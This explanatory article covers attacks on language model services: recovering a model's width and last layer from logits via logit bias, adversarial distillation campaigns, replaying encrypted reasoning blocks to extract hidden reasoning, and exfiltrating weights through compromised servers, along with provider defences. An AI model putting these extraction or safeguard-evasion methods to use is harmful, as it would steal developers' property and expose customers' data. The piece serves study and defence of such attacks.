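If a model's third logit is always the sum of the other two, three prompts might give the logit vectors (2, 1, 3), (0, 4, 4) and (5, −1, 4). The attacker doesn't know the weights $W$, but he can check that the last vector is 2.5 times the first minus 0.875 times the second. No matter how many prompts he tries, he never finds more than two linearly independent vectors, so he knows the model's width is two.

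For a real model, the attacker puts $n$ logit vectors side by side in a matrix $Q$. Since $Q = WH$, where the columns of $H$ are the hidden states, the rank of $Q$ (its number of independent columns) cannot exceed $h$. Once he has more than $h$ sufficiently varied vectors, the rank equals $h$. Rounding makes every column look slightly independent, so he calculates the singular values of $Q$, which measure how far the vectors spread in each of a set of perpendicular directions. About $h$ of them are large and the rest are tiny, and the position of the sharp drop gives the width. Carlini and colleagues tested six open models and came within one of the true width on five. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where they measured 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 directions at normal precision.

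The same data give the last layer, with one ambiguity. In the tiny model, the attacker can simply write down his first two vectors as columns:

$$\tilde W = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&4\\3&4\end{pmatrix} = W\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&4\end{pmatrix} = WG.$$

In practice he uses the singular value decomposition $Q = U\Sigma V^\top$ and takes $\tilde W = U\Sigma$, which is more precise when he has extra vectors. Either way he recovers $WG$ for some unknown invertible $h \times h$ matrix $G$. Further queries cannot completely reveal $G$, because a model with last layer $WG$ and hidden states $G^{-1}g(p)$ would return exactly the same logits. Carlini and colleagues prove that the earlier layers of a transformer (the usual design for language models) can be adjusted to produce those hidden states. The ambiguity is smaller in transformers that rescale the hidden state to a standard length, as most do, but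 Carlini and colleagues had no efficient way to exploit this.

### Getting the logits from a restricted interface

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned all its logits. Several services returned the logarithms of the five highest probabilities and accepted a logit bias, a number that the customer adds to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. Developers use the bias to ban a word or favour certain answers, but an attacker can use it to push any token into the top five.

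Suppose token $R$ is the most likely one for a prompt, and the attacker adds a large bias $B$ to token $i$. Both log-probabilities, $y_i$ and $y_R$, now appear in the answer. Their difference, less the bias, is the original gap between the logits:

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B.$$

With five probabilities per answer, one for $R$ and four for new tokens, each query reveals four logits. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries for a single prompt. The attacker needs at least $h$ prompts, so if each answer returns $K$ log-probabilities, recovering the final layer takes roughly

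$$\frac{h \times l}{K-1}$$

queries, or about 100 million for a width of 4,096. Finding only the width is cheaper because he needs just over $h$ tokens for each prompt instead of the whole vocabulary. That takes about $h^2/(K-1)$ queries, or 4.2 million here. Doubling the width of the model would double the cost of stealing the layer and quadruple the cost of measuring the width.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues measured the widths of five of its production models, and OpenAI confirmed that all five measurements were correct. They recovered the last layer of two of the models and estimated the cost of doing so for the other three.

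| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, who had discovered the same weakness independently, published an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). The singular values they computed dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty answers can only add spurious directions, which make the width look larger. Most known models of that width have around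 7 billion parameters, though a model that uses only part of its network for each token could have many more.

### How providers changed their interfaces

The attack still works when the endpoint hides some or all of the probabilities, but it takes more queries. If the endpoint returns only the top token's probability, the attacker can lower another token's logit by 1 and see how much the top token's probability rises. If the top token had a probability of 50% and the other token 10%, the top token rises to about 53.4%, and he can calculate the 10% from that rise. This takes about one query per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the endpoint returns five probabilities. If the endpoint returns no probabilities, he can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token. The smallest bias that achieves this equals the gap between that token's logit and the top token's. By testing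 many tokens at once, Carlini and colleagues reduced this to 3.7 queries per logit, about fifteen times as many as with five probabilities.

Removing the logit bias is much more effective. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, but warned that honest customers would lose a useful feature. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of banned tokens, which would preserve one of its main uses. They also showed that a provider could hide a model's width by adding extra dimensions filled with faint random noise, which made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

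After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive. The restrictions came in stages, and according to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), OpenAI's interface still accepted a logit bias and returned the top token's log-probability in June 2025. That is enough to find any token's log-probability by binary search. The paper uses these values to recover hidden prompts, the instructions that a developer places before the user's text.

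By July 2026, most commercial providers returned only the log-probability of the token the model generated and no longer accepted a logit bias, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Some of the services that Liu and colleagues list return more, but even twenty probabilities are of limited use without a logit bias, because they cover only the most likely tokens, which vary by prompt. The attack needs values for the same few thousand tokens across thousands of prompts.

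### What the answers still reveal

Ellis and colleagues found a slow way to collect those values. Their attack, NightVision, sends prompts made of strange sequences, such as mixtures of emoji, Braille and Arabic, that lead the model to spread its probability over many possible next tokens. It samples each prompt repeatedly until thousands of tokens have each appeared at least once after every prompt. The matrix of their log-probabilities then shows the drop in singular values, but less sharply.

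NightVision estimated the width of 32 open models with an average error of 23%. Its estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. Ellis and colleagues also estimated the number of layers and parameters from the delay before the first token of an answer, with an average error of about 53% for models above 3 billion parameters. Models with billions of parameters required more than 200 billion tokens each. At $1 per million tokens, an attacker would pay over $200,000 for a rough description of the architecture and get none of the weights.

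Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) showed in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that an interface that lists all tokens in order of probability, without any numbers, approximately reveals the model's last layer. The provider can prevent this by limiting the list to a small enough number of top tokens.

An interface that accepts a logit bias can leak more than the earlier attacks extract. Those attacks recover only the differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, use rounding to recover that amount. Floating-point numbers are spaced further apart as they get larger, with the spacing doubling at each power of two, so whether a tiny bias changes the winning token depends partly on how large the logits are. Under stated assumptions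 about the arithmetic, at most 52 queries determine a pair of logits exactly, even when the endpoint returns only tokens. In a separate experiment, also using only tokens, they recovered the whole last layer of a small model, with the same kind of ambiguity as before. Subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias can stop the rounding leak, but it would not hide the differences between logits.

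Logits also contain information about the input. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three open models and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a blue sphere. They trained simple classifiers to predict other facts about the image from the logits. The logits for "yes" and "no" mostly reflected things that affected the answer, such as blur. Given more logits, the classifiers could reliably predict the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned, and could identify other objects to some extent. The caller who sent the image learns nothing new from this. But if the hospital kept an X-ray's logits in a log with looser access rules than the image, someone reading the log might learn more than the one-word answer.

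### How far exact recovery reaches

None of these later attacks has a published result on a current commercial model that matches Carlini and colleagues' exact recoveries on ada and babbage. Ellis and colleagues, Finlayson and colleagues, and Chen and Gong all tested their methods on models whose weights were already public. If a service has removed both probabilities and the logit bias, none of these methods can recover even the last layer of its model.

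The last layer is also a small part of a model. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 131 million, roughly 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is 0.4%. The attacker cannot run the model with this layer alone, because he cannot calculate the hidden state for a new prompt. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer and no obvious way to extract the layer before it.

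The earlier layers are harder to recover because they are not linear. The attacker sees their effect only through the hidden state, which he knows only up to the unknown $G$, and he cannot set their inputs freely. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) treats what an attacker could learn about the next layer down as an open question about the geometry of a curved surface. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover attention weights, which determine how a model combines information from different tokens, but only in a simplified setting with no immediate practical use.

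Even narrowing down $G$ takes many queries and a lot of computation. The model rescales its hidden state to lie on a sphere, so the logits lie on a stretched sphere, an ellipsoid, whose shape contains further information about the last layer. According to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), the number of queries needed to find that shape grows slightly faster than $h^3$, and the computing time grows as $h^6$. For a width of $h = 4{,}096$, $h^3$ is about 70 billion and $h^6$ is about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Carlini and colleagues suggest also using the fact that providers often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, since very few choices of $G$ would turn $\tilde W$ into a matrix of such coarse values. Finding the right choice is computationally hard in general, though it might be easier for particular models.

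A rough count shows why no clever method could copy a whole large model from a few answers. To reproduce $N$ unknown weights of $k$ bits each, the answers must supply about as many bits as the weights contain:

$$\text{answers needed} \gtrsim \frac{N \times k}{\text{bits of information per answer}}.$$

Seven billion weights at 16 bits each come to 112 billion bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so an attacker who sees only text would need more than 6 billion tokens. If the endpoint returned every logit at 16 bits, fewer than 2 million answers could be enough. The saving is limited because only 4,096 of the 100,000 logits in each answer are independent. These minimums assume that the weights have no pattern to exploit and that the attacker knows nothing about them beforehand. Nobody knows how to get near these minimums for deep networks. Someone who wants a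 working model has easier options, such as training an imitation on the answers or stealing the weight files.

The hospital's model could be much easier to copy if most of it is already public. Suppose the hospital downloaded an open model, left its layers unchanged and trained only a new last layer that scores diagnosis codes. The attacker can download the same model and calculate the hidden state $g(x)$ for any text $x$ himself. If the endpoint returns the probability of every code, then for any two codes

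$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i - w_j)\cdot g(x) + (b_i - b_j).$$

This is the logistic regression attack again, with the hidden state in place of the patient's measurements. For a width of 4,096, the attacker would need about 4,097 varied texts, or somewhat more to compensate for rounding. He learns only the differences between codes, but these determine the answers, so his copy would give the same answers as the hospital's model. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 attack by Zanella-Beguelin and colleagues on models built this way. If the hospital fine-tunes all the layers instead, the attacker can no longer calculate $g(x)$ from the public model, and the equations have too many unknowns to solve this way.

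## Training a copy on a model's answers

An attacker who cannot calculate a model's weights can still use its answers to train another model to behave like it. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. In its *Issue Brief* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, distinguishes this practice from adversarial distillation, which often involves covertly accessing someone else's model and breaching its terms of use.

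The steps are much the same either way. A software company might pay for access to the hospital's discharge-letter model, secretly planning to build a rival product. It would first choose prompts. The student will learn the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of input it sees, so the company needs invented patient notes from many wards. It might write a few hundred by hand and use another model to turn them into 50,000 variations.

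Next, the caller sends the prompts and saves the answers. The Frontier Model Forum describes callers who ask a model to write out its reasoning, criticise reasoning they supply, or grade another model's work and explain the grade.

The company then filters what it has collected, dropping duplicates and answers that broke off early. A program can test computer code by running it, but a person or another model has to judge a summary of a patient's notes. The company will probably throw out refusals too, since they don't attract customers.

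The company then trains the student by ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, usually starting from an open model that already writes well.

Finally, the company tests the student on notes it kept out of training. It needs to compare the student's answers with doctors' judgements as well as with the teacher's answers, because a student that closely matches the teacher also copies its mistakes. If the student does badly on children's letters, the company writes more prompts about children and repeats the process.

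Distillation originally meant something stricter. At each position, the student matched its whole probability distribution $p_S$ to the teacher's, $p_T$, by lowering

$$-\sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\ln p_S(v),$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives pneumonia a probability of 0.84 and heart failure 0.11. A student that sees one written answer learns "pneumonia", while a student that sees the probabilities also learns which diagnosis came second. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter article from February 2026, points out that commercial interfaces do not reveal enough for the strict method, and describes today's distillation as training on synthetic data. The strict method would work on a hospital endpoint that returns the probability of every diagnosis code.

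### What the student learns

The student does not acquire the teacher's weights. It can have a different size and architecture, and it imitates the teacher only on inputs that resemble the prompts. On other inputs, it relies on its earlier training. It learns nothing from the hospital's letters beyond what the teacher's answers contained. But a thief who wants a useful product may not care about any of this. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights and that distillation gets around those defences.

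Safeguards do not transfer reliably, and the filtering step may be one reason. A student learns to refuse requests for help with a weapon if its training set contains such requests and the teacher's refusals. A company that wants a coding model has little reason to ask about weapons, and if it filters out refusals, it loses the few examples it happened to collect. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilled models may combine strong abilities with little of the teacher's safety training.

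Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports from its own research in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected answers contain little about either subject. It attributes this to the distilled model picking up general reasoning, which improves its performance on nearly every task.

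### The 2026 disclosures

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. MiniMax's requests focused on coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot's also covered data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme and write out the reasoning behind completed answers.

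Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used proxy services, businesses that open large numbers of accounts and resell access. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. It spread its accounts across Anthropic's own interface and cloud platforms, and when Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

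To identify who was behind the accounts, Anthropic compared internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic says the metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

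This evidence is detailed about who sent the requests, although Anthropic describes it without publishing the underlying records. It is weaker on what the companies did with the answers, because a provider can see what leaves its endpoint but usually can't see how another company trains its models. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports American export controls on advanced chips, and its February post argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for them.

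Other American developers made similar accusations that month. In testimony to the Senate in April, Toner (2026) cited a Google report on threats to its AI systems and a letter from OpenAI to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI named Chinese entities, according to CNAS, but Google described the activity without identifying anyone.

In its September report, Anthropic describes much larger campaigns and accuses seven Chinese companies. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot. DeepSeek's total reached 12.1 million in 14 days of July, about 80 times its February figure. Anthropic also accuses Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, of collecting Claude's reasoning and using Claude to clean it up for training. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters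 asked it in October about Anthropic's accusations.

Some of the methods in the September report relied on other people's requests. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training. Xiaomi replayed its customers' conversations through Claude afterwards. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries between users and Claude. The customers in these cases also lost data, because the forwarded requests included working passwords and internal company documents. Anthropic says the customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek were likely unaware of the forwarding. A hospital that bought cheap model access through such an intermediary could lose its patients' notes even if nobody attacked its own endpoint.

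### How much copying explains

Interconnects doubted that the February campaigns had made much difference to the Chinese models. It called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for a large model and probably the work of a small team. For Moonshot and MiniMax, it assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens. The open model Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens in its comparable fine-tuning dataset, and Interconnects considered ten times as much reasonable.

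But more data does not guarantee a better student. Interconnects reports that researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers, so working out how to use those answers is a research problem. The best models also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Another model's answers cannot replace the student's own attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the computing. On this view, a company that has distilled Claude still has to do that computing itself.

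The September figures weaken the argument from quantity. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to roughly 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, though no outside party has published their actual length. The reinforcement learning argument holds up better, but a teacher model can still write the tasks and grade the student's attempts, even if it cannot make those attempts for the student. Anthropic says that Zhipu used Claude for both writing and grading. Without a teacher, the student's developer would need experts or a strong model of its own to do that work.

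Sources also disagree about how good the resulting models are. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) quotes a White House claim, from a memorandum of 23 April, that models built by covert distillation do not match the original's full performance but can appear comparable on selected tests. Lebovic replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. But a strong student model may owe some of its strength to the developer's own engineering and training, so its performance alone does not show how much it gained from the teacher. Just Security, a national-security journal, concludes that outsiders can hardly measure what a given distillation campaign contributed, and that the benefit probably varies with the ability copied and the developer's skill in using the data.

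The evidence suggests that distillation is useful, but none of these sources shows that it accounts for most of the Chinese models' progress. Companies would probably not maintain thousands of false accounts unless they considered the data useful, and a developer without its own training data for some skill could gain a lot quickly from distillation.

### Limits, detectors and watermarks against many accounts

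Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, which a programmer who uses Claude heavily could send in a few weeks. Later disclosures allow the same calculation. The figures for Alibaba's six-week campaign come from an Anthropic letter to two senators, as reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The other figures come from Anthropic's September report.

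| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| February's three campaigns combined | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 |
| Alibaba, at its daily peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 in one day |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 |

A limit on each account does little against such numbers. If an attacker wants $N$ exchanges in $d$ days and the provider allows $c$ per account per day, the attacker needs

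$$k = \frac{N}{c\,d}$$

accounts. Sixteen million exchanges in 30 days, with a limit of 100 a day, would take about 5,300 accounts. To make 24,000 accounts insufficient, the provider would have to set the limit below 23 a day, which many honest customers would exceed before lunch. Averages hide the busiest accounts, and a limit would have affected Alibaba on its peak day. It would then have had to spread the load over more accounts. A hospital that knows every caller can set much tighter quotas than a company that sells to the public.

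Older detectors compare each account's queries with normal traffic and raise an alarm when the difference is too large to be due to chance. They were mostly designed for attacks on small models, in which the attacker sends artificial inputs that are spaced unusually evenly or clustered where the model's answer changes. An attacker who splits the queries among several accounts leaves less evidence in each one.

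Suppose 5% of ordinary requests ask for detailed reasoning, but 10% of an attacker's do. In an account with 56 requests, an attacker would make five or six of these on average, and an ordinary user about three. About 6% of innocent accounts would have six or more by chance, so the provider could not ban accounts on that basis. If it knew that 5,380 of the attacker's accounts belonged together, it would see about 30,000 of these requests instead of the expected 15,000, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

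When an attacker spreads queries across many accounts, query-pattern detection works only if the provider can tell which accounts belong together. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and operated in sync, which made them easier to connect. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise. Proxies also dilute the pattern by adding other customers' traffic. If the attacker replays real customers' conversations, as Anthropic says Xiaomi did, the inputs look normal because real customers wrote them.

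A watermark works on the answers. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each position, depending on the preceding tokens, and the model slightly favours one half. A reader notices nothing. Somebody with the key counts the favoured tokens, $g$, in a text of $T$ tokens and calculates how far the count is from the half expected by chance:

$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}.$$

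A student trained on enough watermarked text can learn a weak version of the watermark's preference for certain tokens. If 52% of the student's tokens came from the favoured half, 1,000 tokens would give a $z$ of 1.3, which is unremarkable, but 100,000 would give 12.6. The teacher's owner can collect that many by querying the student.

Splitting the work among accounts does not remove this kind of watermark, because every account receives text marked with the same key. It would defeat a scheme that gave each customer a separate key to trace leaks, since each key would mark only a tiny part of the student's training data. Having another model reword the answers before training works better for the attacker, and mixing in other data also weakens the signal. A one-word diagnosis is too short to carry a watermark. Because watermarked text also circulates on the web, a weak trace in a model does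 not prove that its developer ran a copying campaign. At best, a watermark provides evidence of copying after the student exists, and it does not stop the answers from leaving.

### Reading the hidden reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace is especially valuable to a distiller because the student can imitate each intermediate step instead of inferring how the teacher reached its conclusion. Providers therefore hide the trace or show only a summary. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues reconstructed approximate traces from the visible answers and summaries of GPT-5.4 mini. A small Qwen model trained with those traces solved 76.0% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone.

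The model needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues. To avoid storing it, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sent it to the customer as an encrypted block, which the customer's software returned with the next message. The customer could not read the block, but the provider's servers decrypted it for the model.

Panfilov and colleagues found that the provider would usually accept these blocks in another session, from another user and with another of its models. An attacker could obtain a block from a strong model with good safeguards, attach it to a request to a cheaper model from the same provider, and prompt that model to copy out the reasoning. Monitoring the strong model would not have revealed the attack, because it never received a suspicious request. Claude Fable 5 was an exception, since the other Claude models could not read its blocks. At the prices of the time, decoding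 10,000 traces would have cost about $720.

The researchers never saw the original text, so they could only compare its length with that of the recovered text. Providers bill customers for reasoning tokens and report how many each answer used. Panfilov and colleagues report in a summary of the work that, across 120 programming problems per model, the median ratio of recovered tokens to reported tokens was 1.00 for all three providers, and between 82% and 89% of traces came within 5% of the reported length. The recovered text was also about five times as long as the provider's own summaries.

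The sibling generates its copy token by token, so a copy of the right length could still be paraphrased or invented. A second result makes wholesale invention less plausible. The researchers decoded 315,320 blocks that developers had published in logs of their sessions with AI agents, and found 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and 367 pieces of personal information. Some of the 367 came from invented people in test data. In logs from real users, they counted 704 sensitive items, including names, and 64 of these appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. A developer who had removed a password from the readable text could still have published it inside a block he could not read.

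A researcher named Green told the providers in May 2026 that blocks could be reused, but by Green's account they did not acknowledge any security implications. After Panfilov and colleagues later reported the full attack, the providers acknowledged it and the attack stopped working. The main fix was to include session information in the block's authentication code, so that the provider accepts a block only in its original conversation and with the model that produced it. The reasoning is still only partly hidden, because the model must read it to continue the conversation, and someone may find another way to make that model repeat it.

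In a September report, Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of having already used this weakness by saving encrypted reasoning, starting new sessions and getting Claude to write the reasoning out. Extracting hidden reasoning could matter in court. In July, LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that ordinary answers make a weak trade-secret claim because anyone with an account can get them, but that the case would be different if distillers could obtain complete hidden reasoning.

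### Anthropic's October defences

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) claimed, on early evidence, that new measures had reduced the data that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. These measures restrict how reasoning data moves between accounts, block requests that try to extract it, and raise the cost of repeated attempts.

KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes the restrictions on reasoning data. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, accounts opened on Anthropic's API since 31 August cannot edit certain earlier parts of a conversation, because Anthropic had found that attackers often changed what came before the reasoning to make Claude reveal it. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read the reasoning traces of recent ones. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original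 request can use the trace, so an attacker can no longer collect traces through thousands of unrelated accounts and decode them all through another.

The second measure is a two-stage classifier, a pair of models trained to recognise attempts to extract reasoning. It classifies requests by their content, so an attacker cannot hide an obvious attempt by dividing the work among accounts. But an attacker can look for wording that the classifier misses. According to Anthropic's September report, one company sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to see which would reveal Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

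Bans, usage caps and charges address this kind of searching. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since 24 September Anthropic has billed for some blocked requests, even if Claude produced no answer. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of a campaign. At Alibaba's peak rate of 3 million exchanges a day, two hours would still allow 250,000 exchanges. According to the September report, Anthropic also tries to identify accounts that belong to one organisation and act against them together, and it can require suspicious customers to prove their identity.

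Anthropic measured these results itself, and KultureGeek notes that they are not an independent audit. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report, specifies that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. If the number of exchanges fell by the same factor, a campaign of 151 million would shrink to about 15 million with a 10-fold reduction, close to the February total, or to about 1.5 million with a 100-fold reduction.

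Anthropic also claims a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which does not measure how many extraction attempts get through. At that rate, the classifier could still wrongly block up to 20 requests a day from a hospital that sent 20,000 legitimate ones, and the hospital might have to pay for the blocked requests. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

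The measures should make hidden reasoning considerably harder to collect, but Anthropic does not know how long they will work, according to Clubic. Distillers can still collect Claude's ordinary answers, which are enough to train a student model, though a weaker one. They can also buy old transcripts from a reseller or use another provider's model. Anthropic says that when the safeguards on Claude Fable frustrated Zhipu's attempts to copy the model's cybersecurity skills, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because they thought both had weaker safeguards.

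## Weights leaving through a compromised inference server

An attacker who controls the serving machine, whether as an intruder or through a malicious model package, can copy the model's actual weights from memory, whereas distillation produces only an imitation. The quickest way to get the weights out is to upload them to the attacker's own machine, but network rules can block that connection, and a service perimeter can stop the attacker from copying the files to an outside storage bucket. However, the server must still answer its users, and the attacker controls what it sends. The attacker can therefore query the endpoint from an ordinary account and receive pieces of the weights disguised as answers.

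The hospital cannot stop weights from leaving this way without shutting down the endpoint. It can only slow the theft, so that its staff have time to notice or the model is out of date before the thief has copied all of them.

### How long a theft takes

The time in days is the compressed size of the weights divided by the daily output that the attacker can use unnoticed:

$$T = \frac{M/k}{D \times u}.$$

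Here $M$ is the size of the weights, $k$ is the factor by which the attacker can compress them, $D$ is the amount of data the server may send per day, and $u$ is the share of $D$ that the attacker can use without anyone noticing.

Suppose the weights take up 1 TB and the server is allowed to send 1 TB a day. An attacker who uses all of that output and compresses nothing can steal the weights in one day. If honest users need only 100 GB a day, the provider can cap output at that amount, and the same theft takes ten days.

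Two papers give some idea of $k$ and $u$. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports compressing a model 16-fold with little loss of ability. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check on outgoing answers that leaves attackers less than 0.5% of the capacity they would have without it.

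| Daily output | Share the attacker can use | Compression | Time to steal 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 100% | none | 1 day |
| 100 GB | 100% | none | 10 days |
| 100 GB | 100% | 16-fold | 15 hours |
| 100 GB | 0.5% | none | 2,000 days |
| 100 GB | 0.5% | 16-fold | 125 days |

Together, the cap and the check make the theft take 10 × 200 = 2,000 times as long. Compression then cuts that time by a factor of 16, to 125 times the original. If the cap is the only defence, compression more than cancels it.

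The delay needed depends on how long the model stays valuable. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that finish before anyone can react, leaks over days or weeks that an incident team may be able to interrupt, and leaks over months or years. A leading commercial model may have a successor after 125 days, but a hospital might use the same model for years.

### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data a machine or network may send out in a given time. Equipment outside the server has to enforce it, since the attacker could remove a limit set in the server's own software. Without a limit, an attacker could send out 1 TB of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second line in about 13 minutes.

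Text answers need very little outbound bandwidth. A page of 500 words is about 3 kilobytes, so a user who receives ten pages a day receives 30 kilobytes, and 33 million such users together receive about 1 TB a day. A single server handles a small fraction of that traffic, so its cap on outbound data can be low. The provider also needs a cap on the total across all servers, because an attacker may control many of them. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights.

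In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had placed preliminary limits on egress from the systems that hold its weights. It expects to lower these limits over time until an attacker who has otherwise compromised its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. In the accompanying report, Anthropic describes this control as more experimental than its other measures and says it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. The security standard it was meeting covers criminal groups and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically.

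A common scale for such defences comes from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, who wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) for RAND, an American research institute. It has five security levels:

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level attackers |
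| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of them |

The top level, SL5, is more tentative than the others, since it describes a system that could plausibly stop such operations. The answer stream is only one of the routes a provider has to defend. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack vectors in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

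*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, preliminary draft, March 2026) proposes requirements for the top security level. Hardware would limit the flow of data out of an isolated "Weight Enclave", so the limit would hold even if nobody detected the theft. The wider network around the enclave would have no outside connection, so a public prediction endpoint could not run there. The draft is mainly meant for a laboratory that uses its models internally to automate AI research. Its listed contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though the draft notes that a listing does not mean endorsement.

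An egress limit restricts only the traffic that passes through it. Companies copy weights between machines when they release a model, make a backup or train across several sites, and these transfers need fast connections. An attacker who can use one of these connections to move the weights to a machine outside the limit can upload them from there. Thiergart and colleagues would therefore ban direct network links between enclaves and send large transfers on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this might make training across distant sites infeasible.

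Services that produce images or speech have a similar problem, because an attacker can use any fast internal link between the language model's server and the machine that assembles the finished output. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the two machines so that the language model's server can send only as much data as its text requires.

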